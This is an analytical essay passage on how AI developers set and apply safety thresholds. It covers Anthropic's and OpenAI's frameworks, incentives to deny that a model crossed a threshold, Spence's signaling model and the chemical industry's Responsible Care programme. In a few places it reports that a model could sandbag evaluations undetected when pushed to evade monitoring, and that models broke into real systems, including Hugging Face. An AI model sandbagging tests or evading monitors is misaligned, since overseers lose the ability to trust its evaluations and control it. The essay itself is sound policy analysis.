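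OpenAI's equivalent threshold is much higher. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The High threshold below it covers a model that helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career assistant would. A company whose research ran three times as fast as in 2024 could stay at High. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic's list consists of plans. The more expensive obligation is attached to the higher threshold, as it would be if cost influenced the choice. But this is a single comparison, and a company could also set OpenAI's threshold because it thinks only a fivefold speed-up is dangerous.

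### The missing threshold for hacking

In version 2.2, Anthropic listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a danger it was still assessing. It was unsure where to put a threshold, and said evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It aimed to settle the matter in a future version, but version 3.0 dropped the category and version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking either.

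GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may have decided that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk partly supports this, since its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most cybercrime falls well short of that, even though it is thought to cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI took the opposite view in its own framework, warning that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software could lead to catastrophe if one person used it against military or industrial systems.

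The commercial explanation is stronger here than for automated research because a threshold anywhere near Anthropic's 2025 description would probably have applied at once. That description included finding new chains of unknown software flaws, and Axios reported that by August 2026 the company had found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

Yet Anthropic still bears much of the cost that a threshold would bring. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company says that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. By leaving out the threshold, Anthropic avoided the commitment and the need to tell the public whether each new model had crossed it. OpenAI had to answer that question about Astra and delayed the model as a result. Successive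 versions of Anthropic's policy show that the company said it would work towards a threshold, then dropped the category without giving a reason in the policy. The wording doesn't show whether it did so because of cost or because it had changed its mind about the danger.

### Low, Medium and persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels, called Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the lower two because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". If that is right, removing them changed no obligations. But outsiders lost information, because they could tell from a Medium rating that a model was getting closer to High, and they can't tell this when a company says only that the model is below High.

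Removing persuasion had more serious consequences, because that category also had High and Critical levels. The old Critical level described content powerful enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its bans on using its products for political campaigning, and its misuse investigations. It argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and do not fit its definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk.

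The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that other teams and society at large should deal with Medium-level persuasion. But he did not see how a "society-level response" could handle a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning, and he thought OpenAI could not pass on responsibility for the High level either. He wrote that a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems, and he worried that the new criteria would delay work on some dangers until it was too late.

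His objection is hard to answer using OpenAI's own criteria. A tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would surely pose a severe and net new danger. Perhaps OpenAI doubted that it could measure persuasion, or thought that the harms build up slowly enough for society to correct them. But it kept self-improvement as a tracked category partly because the damage might be impossible to undo, and the same could be true of an election won by manipulation. A threshold for manipulation also seems possible to write, since Google DeepMind's framework covers the subject.

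OpenAI has since partly reversed both changes in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, its published summary for the European code of practice. For cyber attacks and weapons, the framework has three tiers. The upper two closely follow High and Critical, and a new bottom tier covers models that offer little more than public sources do. The framework also lists harmful manipulation among its four categories of risk, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels, saying that it may be better to deal with these risks by monitoring models after release. OpenAI included the category when a legal text called for it, but left out the levels that could trigger an obligation. Commercial caution could explain the omission, but so could the poor state of the science.

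### Were the thresholds too high?

Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises concerns about OpenAI's 2025 thresholds, especially the cyber threshold. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the High cyber level is the only one that calls for safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company, so setting it too high also delays those safeguards.

Two of the industry's most demanding thresholds have since turned out to be reachable. Within a year and a half, models reached them, or a developer expected them to. The two cases are OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical and Anthropic's determination in November.

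This does not prove that the companies put them in the right place. AI improved faster than most people expected, so a developer could have tried in 2025 to set a threshold well beyond its coming models and misjudged how soon they would reach it. A better test is whether serious harm occurred before a model crossed the threshold. By that test, the record is less reassuring. An unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had designated no model as Critical before Astra. OpenAI could fairly reply that the High level is meant to cover this sort of attack, and nobody died or lost hundreds of billions of dollars. But the attack suggests that some events most people would want a company to prevent fall between High and Critical.

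### Softer obligations

A company can get much the same result by leaving a threshold where it is and requiring weaker safeguards once a model crosses it. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to meet its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now did not require protection against any sophisticated insiders or anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger with biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is plausible, although a stolen model posted online would also reach large numbers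 of people.

OpenAI left the obligation for Critical models largely unspecified. Its framework says to halt development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement is strict at first, but then depends entirely on what the company specifies. Stein-Perlman similarly complained that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards in general worked, so in his view the framework was not much of a commitment.

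OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 1 September 2026 it judged Astra under the 2025 version and set out the required safeguards in the same statement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wanted before major training runs. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while its own model waited to meet it, an awkward position for any company. But it had also paused training for two weeks, and in August it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, so the obligation held up training even though it was vague.

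Anthropic declined to weaken its higher safeguards in this way and instead made them recommendations for the whole industry. It set itself goals that are "not hard commitments", although it says it will grade itself on them publicly and try not to lower a goal simply because it has missed it. Some goals are specific enough to check, such as making its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

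The change greatly reduced what Anthropic must do when a model crosses the upper threshold for automated research. Under version 2.2, crossing it would have required at least enough security to stop state-level thieves, which Karnofsky expected to mean pausing or severely restricting the models. Under the current policy, crossing it leads to research projects, better monitoring and more reports. GovAI describes the argument for the change, which is that burdensome obligations gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed the threshold. The November determination fits that argument, since Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold even though its newest model, taken alone, had not. It equally fits the suspicion that companies are candid about a threshold once crossing it has become much less burdensome.

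Anthropic has since delayed training its latest model, which its plans for the threshold did not call for. On 1 December, Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, to make sure the model met safety standards. Since April, the policy has said that Anthropic may consider a pause even when no commitment requires one.

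## Deciding that a model has not crossed

A threshold places little burden on its developer until a model comes near it. Moving the threshold at that point is awkward because everyone can see the timing. The developer can avoid the same burden more quietly by deciding that the model has not crossed. Company staff make that decision, and outsiders seldom see enough of the test results to challenge it.

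Suppose that a model has crossed a threshold and its developer knows it. If the developer says so, it pays K, the yearly cost of the obligations. If it denies the crossing, it loses money only if outsiders find out. Call the chance of that e and the resulting loss of reputation R. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will deny the crossing whenever

K > e × R

In another invented example, R is $500 million and e is 10%, so the expected loss from a false denial is $50 million. Lying would not pay if the obligations cost $10 million, but it would if they cost $100 million, and the chance of exposure would have to double to 20% to remove the gain. If crossing means a long pause that costs $3 billion, even certain exposure would not deter the company from lying.

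Developers rarely know for sure, though, whether a model has crossed. If the evidence leaves even odds, the expected loss from a denial falls to 25. The chance of exposure probably falls too, since critics can hardly prove that a verdict on doubtful evidence was wrong. If that chance is 2%, the expected loss is only 5. The developer can also avoid a denial by asking for three more months of testing, which saves a quarter of the year's cost and makes it look thorough.

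### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky described this incentive first-hand in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026 on the day Anthropic released its rewritten policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach its upper thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. Karnofsky thought that the costly pause or slowdown required by the old policy would bring the public little visible benefit, and that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

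His admission deserves more weight than his reassurance. An employee gains little by telling the public that his company had a motive to misjudge its own models. The point did support Karnofsky's case for a policy with lighter consequences, which he had been making for about a year, but he was still saying it about his own employer. The reassurance is harder to assess because he advised on how the company carried out the policy. This kind of pressure affects which arguments people find convincing, so someone who had given in to it might remember only making a sensible judgement. He also doesn't say which decisions he means. One may be the verdict from the same month, admittedly subjective, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold.

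Karnofsky's remedy is to reduce the penalty for an honest answer. The old policy called for safety cases, which are meant to show that a company has met a standard. Anthropic's new Risk Reports describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and he expects staff to find it easier to be candid when a conclusion doesn't bring an unreasonable penalty. In the formula, this lowers K until it is smaller than e × R.

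Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause that let the company loosen its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI write that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that the risk added by its own model was small "even when it wasn't." A developer can therefore admit that a model has crossed a threshold and still avoid the expense by understating how much the crossing matters.

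Williams and Freund prefer the new arrangement, but they recognize that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They don't expect a Risk Report to get the same reaction as a pause, even if the report finds the risk unacceptable and defends releasing the model anyway. The reports also rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### Tests that show neither low nor high risk

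Anthropic has had the most doubt about biology. When it announced its new policy, it said its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests alone can't support a strong argument that the risk is high either, a situation the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

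A trial can be too small to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a rise of ten percentage points in novices' chance of completing a task. It recruits 100 novices and gives half of them the model. Of those without it, 10% succeed, and of those with it, 20% do, so the measured rise is exactly ten points. But the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about −4 to 24 points. The model might not help at all, or it might raise success by more than twice the threshold. To narrow the range to three points either way, the company would need about 1,070 people in each group.

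Someone who wants to release the model can cite the bottom of that range, and someone who fears it can cite the top, without misstating the data. The decision then depends on which side has the burden of proof. While the doubt lasts, a company saves K if it treats the model as below the threshold until tests show otherwise, and pays K if it treats the model as above the threshold until tests rule that out. By Karnofsky's account, the doubt about biology had lasted more than nine months by February 2026. For a company whose obligations cost $100 million a year, treating the model as below the threshold would have saved at least $75 million over that period.

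Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross at a useful moment. The crossing would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk, and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He expects a long period in which a company can't make a good case that risks are low and can't convince many people that they are high.

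### Choices that can tilt a result

A company can also affect the evidence before anyone interprets it, starting with its choice of tests. Some companies choose a benchmark, as xAI does for its limit on how often a model may lie. Every benchmark has weaknesses that a company can cite to discard an unwelcome score. OpenAI could have done this when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, because it was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training. Instead, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

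How hard testers try to draw out a model's ability can matter just as much. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts. With one attempt it will probably fail, but with ten it will succeed at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The better measure depends on the attacker. A hacker can run every program the model writes and keep the one that works, so 89% is closer to the real danger. Someone growing a pathogen can't easily try ten sets of instructions, so 20% may be closer. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations did not sample several answers, and such an omission can benefit the company even if it is unintentional. A team that gets a reassuringly low score has less reason to look for its own mistakes than a team that gets an alarming one.

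Testers must also decide which configuration of a model to measure. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra come from the version available through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. The default version has more restrictions. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests. Testing the default version would have measured Astra's safeguards as well as its hacking ability, and might have made it look weaker.

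The model itself can lower its score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, reports that the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and says Astra is generally less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Even so, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill, even if the testers are honest.

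Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think shows how a company may have to choose which model its verdict covers. Deep Think is a specialised reasoning mode within the Gemini 3 family, and Google upgraded it in February 2026. The results Google reported, as listed by IT Brief UK, include 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles and a rating of 3455 on the competitive programming site Codeforces. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded mode as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google launched later that month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarises that model's abilities, limits and safety.

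A developer could treat an upgrade like Deep Think's as the same model with more time to think and keep the existing verdict, or treat it as a new model that needs another round of tests and perhaps brings new obligations. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a way to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which favours testing again. Google presented the upgrade as an improvement, so the old verdict would be weak evidence about the new version. However, high scores on puzzles and programming contests don't show that Deep Think reached a threshold for weapons or hacking.

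Google's best-documented reply to questions about missing safety information came after it released an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson said the model had undergone pre-release testing, including "assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". Google first gave that answer on 2 April 2025 and had still not published the card a week later. OpenAI also published its safety report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the model. The companies may have run every test properly. But when a developer publishes its results after the release, outsiders can't challenge the verdict until the product is on sale, when a correction is much more expensive.

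### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Some decisions have gone against the developer's commercial interest. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because, in Karnofsky's words, it could no longer make "a good enough case" that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. It didn't claim to have shown that the risk was high, and it could have used that doubt to justify waiting rather than paying for the safeguards. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

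The burden was moderate, however, whereas Karnofsky felt the pressure he describes over the upper thresholds, where the consequence might have been a long pause. The May 2025 decision is good evidence that Anthropic would accept a manageable burden on uncertain evidence, but much weaker evidence of what it would have done if the burden had threatened its position in the industry.

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changes to the filters or exemptions for customers, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Publishing the reasoning let outsiders check it, which raises e, and seems to have influenced staff before any outsider complained.

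### When OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for hacking on 1 September 2026, but some of the trade press had already reported it in August. eWeek published *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) on 19 August, when OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached the level. Axios kept to the more cautious wording.

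| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring |
| 18 August | Might meet Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would "evolve" its framework |
| 1 September | Met Critical | Announced its first Critical designation and limits on access to advanced hacking abilities |
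| 3 September | Met Critical | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The August statements still had practical consequences, because OpenAI tightened its controls while it was in doubt. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, and announced it the next day. It cited a precedent from June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Constantin's report on Astra had described those models as nearing the top biological threshold, but by OpenAI's own account they were nearing the lower one.

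Applying safeguards when it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold was expensive. OpenAI estimated on 18 August that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the hypothetical company that spends $1 billion a year running its models monitored all of that work at the same rate, it would pay another $200 million a year. Anthropic's newer biology filters would cost the same company about $10 million a year.

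OpenAI would probably have faced some of these setbacks whatever it decided about Astra. It attributes the two-week pause in training to the breach of Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. The breach also made it riskier to falsely deny that Astra was Critical, since reporters and governments were already watching the company's models for signs of dangerous hacking ability. A Critical rating also has some value as advertising. The announcement that gave Astra's rating also introduced it as the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. So a company that cared only about its own interests might have reached the same verdict. But OpenAI acted before it had proof, restricted its own research and delayed a major product, which is hard to explain as a way of saving money.

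OpenAI was also changing its rules while it was judging Astra. eWeek wrote that the company was rewriting its whole safety rulebook. OpenAI described the change more mildly, as a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. A company that rewrites its rules as a model reaches the top threshold could easily remove that threshold, but OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition. It was still working on the new rules at the end of September, so they will matter more for Astra's successors.

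Once a developer admits that a model has crossed, it must also decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical designation, having judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic made a similar judgement in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Karnofsky felt pressure over this kind of decision too. OpenAI had already faced a dispute over whether it had applied the right safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

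Safeguards are no easier to judge than capabilities. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch requests the model doesn't refuse, and its leadership decides whether these safeguards together are strong enough to release the product.

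## Setting a threshold low to show responsibility

Concern for reputation can also lead a company to set a threshold low. In the cost model, a company whose obligations were cheap chose the low threshold because it earned the most credit for caution. Outsiders have good reason to give that credit only if a careless company would not have set the same threshold, which depends mostly on what the threshold obliges a company to do.

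### When a promise carries information

The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a visible choice, such as staying longer in education, can make up for missing information in the job market. An employer can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to exaggerate.

In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and a second group is worth 2. Education doesn't change what anyone is worth, but each unit costs a worker in the first group 1, in money and effort, and a worker in the second group 0.5. Suppose employers guess that anyone with at least 1.5 units is in the second group, and pay those workers 2 and everyone else 1. A worker in the first group who got the education would be left with 0.5 (2 − 1.5), so she skips it and takes 1. A worker in the second group would be left with 1.25 (2 − 0.75), so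 she gets it. The employers' guess turns out to be right, so they have no reason to change it.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works the same way. If employers asked for less than 1, both groups would get the education and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. If they asked for more than 2, neither group would get it. The result depends on education costing the less productive workers more, since both groups would make the same choice if it cost them the same.

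For an AI developer, the equivalent is a promise that a careful company can keep more cheaply than a careless one. This is plausible for safeguards, because a careful company would have wanted some of them anyway and already employs people who can build them. Suppose outsiders' trust is worth $40 million a year to a company they are sure is careful and nothing to one they are sure is careless. If half of all developers are careful and nobody can tell which, each developer's trust is worth $20 million a year. The table applies these invented figures, in millions of dollars, to four promises.

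| Promise | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who makes it | What each is left with (careful, careless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doing what everyone already does | 0 | 0 | Both | 20, 20 |
| Build new safeguards, which outsiders check | 15 | 50 | Careful only | 25, 0 |
| Build new safeguards, which hardly anyone checks | 15 | 10 | Both | 5, 10 |
| Stop development for a long time | 60 | 200 | Neither | 20, 20 |

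Any company can make the first promise, and every company does because refusing would look careless. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from it.

The third row uses the figures from the earlier example of a false denial. A careless company makes the promise, skips the work and loses $500 million in reputation if anyone finds out. If the chance of that is 2%, cheating has an expected cost of $10 million, which leaves the company better off than a careful one that spent $15 million on real safeguards and got the same trust. At a 10% chance, as in the second row, the expected cost rises to $50 million, and any chance above 8% (40 ÷ 500) is enough to deter cheating. So outsiders learn little from an expensive promise unless somebody is likely to notice when a company breaks it.

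Two of Spence's assumptions fit AI developers badly. He was writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas the leading developers are few, famous and publish often. Even a promise that is easy to make can therefore carry some information, if breaking it would lead people to doubt the company's later promises. But Spence also assumes that employers find out how productive a worker is after hiring him, and correct their beliefs. A careless AI developer may go for years without a disaster, so outsiders who trust it by mistake may not find out until something goes badly wrong.

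### Anthropic's second level and OpenAI's Medium

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The lowest level carried no obligations and was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. Anthropic's summary of the levels labeled ASL-2 "Our current safety level".

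For the release of ASL-2 models, Anthropic committed to publish a description of each significant new model, enforce rules on acceptable use, let people report problems, train the model to refuse harmful requests and run a classifier to catch them. Anthropic wrote that these measures overlapped substantially with voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. It told business customers in its announcement that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". A rival could have adopted nearly all of these measures without changing anything, so they belong in the table's first row. The main addition was a promise to test regularly for signs that a model was approaching ASL-3.

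A scale of rising danger needs a place for today's models, so writing down such a level is reasonable, and Anthropic was open about describing current practice. The promises that could have distinguished it from a careless company applied to the next level, ASL-3. They included security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to defeat, and a commitment not to release a model if expert testers could get catastrophic help from it. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It correctly expected ASL-3 to become a difficult and binding constraint within a year or two, and activated the ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later.

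Outsiders who trusted Anthropic in 2023 because of the ASL-3 promise could therefore see it keep most of that promise, though it narrowed the security standard in the same month. It never had to pause under the policy, because it replaced its promise to pause in February 2026, before any model had clearly reached the upper thresholds. A company gives up almost nothing by making a promise it expects to rewrite before it falls due. There is no evidence that Anthropic expected to do this, and in the table even a careful company accepts a loss of 15 for safeguards but not a loss of 60 to stop. But the promise to pause made the first policy look so strict, and readers in 2023 could not know how long that promise would last.

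OpenAI's former Medium level obliged the company to do even less. In the framework it published in December 2023, OpenAI rated a model Medium for persuasion if it wrote about as convincingly as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A model was Medium for hacking if it more than doubled an attacker's speed at important tasks, and Medium for autonomy if it could, for example, complete a freelance job on the website Fiverr. OpenAI's obligations on security, release and further development all began at High or above, so the company could sell a Medium model. By April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium for persuasion.

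Medium did have one advantage over ASL-2 as a source of information, because OpenAI had promised to run its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and to have qualified outsiders audit the results. Spence's condition matters for claims that nobody can check, but a rating that an outsider can check is informative even if it costs the company nothing. Similarly, an employer who could test applicants directly wouldn't need to look at their education.

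When OpenAI abolished the lower levels, including Medium, it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the two it kept "map to specific operational commitments". This is evidence against the suspicion that Medium existed to earn easy credit for responsibility, since a company that wanted such credit would have kept a label that required so little of it. The label may not have earned much credit, because calling a product moderately dangerous and then selling it as before is unlikely to make a company look responsible.

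### Who gives the credit

The $40 million in the example stands for several benefits, and the people who provide them differ in how well they can judge a threshold.

Recruits are probably the best judges of a developer's safety framework. They can read it critically, they often know people inside the developer, and once hired they can see whether the company keeps its promises. Every developer also wants to hire them, because few people can do the work.

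Business customers bring in most of the money. They like to hear that a supplier is careful, but they also want the product to keep working, and the two can conflict. In 2023 Anthropic told them that its policy was like the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale, which "ultimately benefits customers". In 2026 some banks and law firms could not accept Anthropic's 30-day data storage, which was a safeguard against misuse, and the company changed it. Customers may therefore reward a company for publishing a low threshold but complain when it has to meet the obligations.

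Strict thresholds help protect investors from a disaster that could wipe out the value of their shares, but investors also lose money if the obligations delay a product. News that a model has crossed a threshold can still please them, since it is a sign that the company's models are very capable. When Anthropic disclosed in its November prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, investors could read the disclosure as a warning or as good news, depending on how cautious or ambitious they were.

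Journalists often cover a framework on the day it appears, before anyone can know whether the company will follow it. On the day OpenAI published its first framework, Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, on the need for science, and observed that people had talked far more about the dangers than about how to prevent them. OpenAI had not yet rated any model High, so the coverage could only describe what the company intended to do.

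Officials can offer lighter supervision, or use a company's document as a template for law. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British policy, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. A government that takes this advice gets a regulatory proposal that Anthropic already follows and helped to write.

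### Amodei's account of the race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition for recruits can also improve safety at other companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

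Amodei calls setting an example for other developers the "Race to the Top". He thinks this works best when the company setting the example is also in the lead, though it still works to some extent when the company is behind. He recognises that staying in the lead has the drawback of speeding up the whole field.

Anthropic's request to candidates gives away an advantage by letting rivals learn why they are losing people. A company that wanted X only to attract staff would prefer to keep that secret. Sharing it makes the next recruit harder to win, which suggests that Amodei wants the practice to spread. A less generous explanation is that, if X is expensive, Anthropic benefits when rivals copy it and take on the expense too.

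He names no rival and gives no example of X, so readers can't check how often rivals' interest led to action. Some other evidence supports him. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's and credited other organisations in it for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind also adopted a broadly similar framework and that some companies have built filters against biological weapons that resemble its own. Filters cost money to run, so at least one expensive practice spread along with the frameworks.

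Still, a rival that keeps losing candidates will look for the easiest way to stop losing them. If candidates say they chose Anthropic because it has a published policy, the rival can simply publish one. If they say they chose it because it tested its filters for months and explained in public why it trusted them, publishing a policy won't be enough. Recruiting therefore pushes companies towards real safeguards only as far as recruits can tell them from a written policy, which they can probably do better than anyone else outside the company.

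In the table, a careful company that alone builds safeguards is left with 25. It loses its reputational advantage if every rival does the same, because outsiders go back to treating all companies alike. The leader then has to find another way to stand out. The public may be safer by then, but a company racing only for credit would have little reason to continue.

### The chemical industry's experience

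American chemical companies tried something similar in 1989. The share of people with a favourable view of the industry was falling, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Researchers could measure the results because the law required factories to report their toxic emissions.

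The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what a company should organise, but each company decided how much to achieve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. Members graded themselves each year, and nobody from outside had to check the grades. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for non-compliance. A board member described the approach as a velvet glove without an iron fist. AI safety frameworks that no law enforces have a similar structure.

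King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the emissions data to study which companies joined and whether joining made them cleaner. They covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated what a plant of each factory's size and type would normally emit, and scored the factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They then combined the factory scores for each company.

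Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were those that did most of their business in chemicals. Membership was also more common among companies that polluted more than others of the same kind, and among companies in the more polluting branches of the industry.

Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler comparison, they improved their relative emissions more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they advised caution about claiming the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped its members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

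A dirty company has two reasons to join a programme like this. The first is that it can hide among cleaner members, since the public can't tell them apart, and point to its membership after an accident. The second is that it has more to learn from the other members. Only the first reason is cynical, but either would bring in poor performers, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied if the programme doesn't check its members. The third row of the table describes the cynical case, in which the careless company keeps more of the benefit than the careful one.

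King and Lenox acknowledge that their result could be skewed because members may have reported emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object more strongly in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, arguing that the simpler comparison ignored companies' reasons for joining, and that the other relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable output figures.

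Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, they used facts about a company's other plants. For instance, pressure on a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it more willing to join, but shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to another, so they ran statistical checks on the assumption that it doesn't.

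They also found that members' plants didn't reduce their pollution, relative to output, any more than similar plants belonging to non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% compared with the others, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The programme looked very successful in the uncorrected averages, where members' air pollution fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s and non-members' fell by 2.6%.

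Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party checks. Both studies looked mainly at the years before outside checks, so they are evidence about unenforced codes and can't settle whether the reformed programme worked.

AI differs from chemicals in ways that make the result only a rough guide. Most people in the 1980s did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless one could avoid being singled out. AI has only a few leading developers, each publishes its own framework, and groups such as METR compare the frameworks line by line. But anyone could look up what a chemical plant had released, and nobody publishes a yearly figure for the risk an AI model adds. Researchers therefore cannot yet test safety frameworks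 as these studies tested Responsible Care. The companies that published thresholds first were also among those with the most capable models. They may have been more careful, or they may have acted first because they had the most to fear from an accident, as King and Lenox found in the chemical industry.

King and Lenox thought that such codes probably need penalties from "informed outsiders". They pointed to the nuclear industry, where an industry association also oversaw safety. That association twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds a reason why companies left to themselves may do too little. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, so each company gains from the others' efforts whether or not it makes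 any.

### Announcing that a model is dangerous

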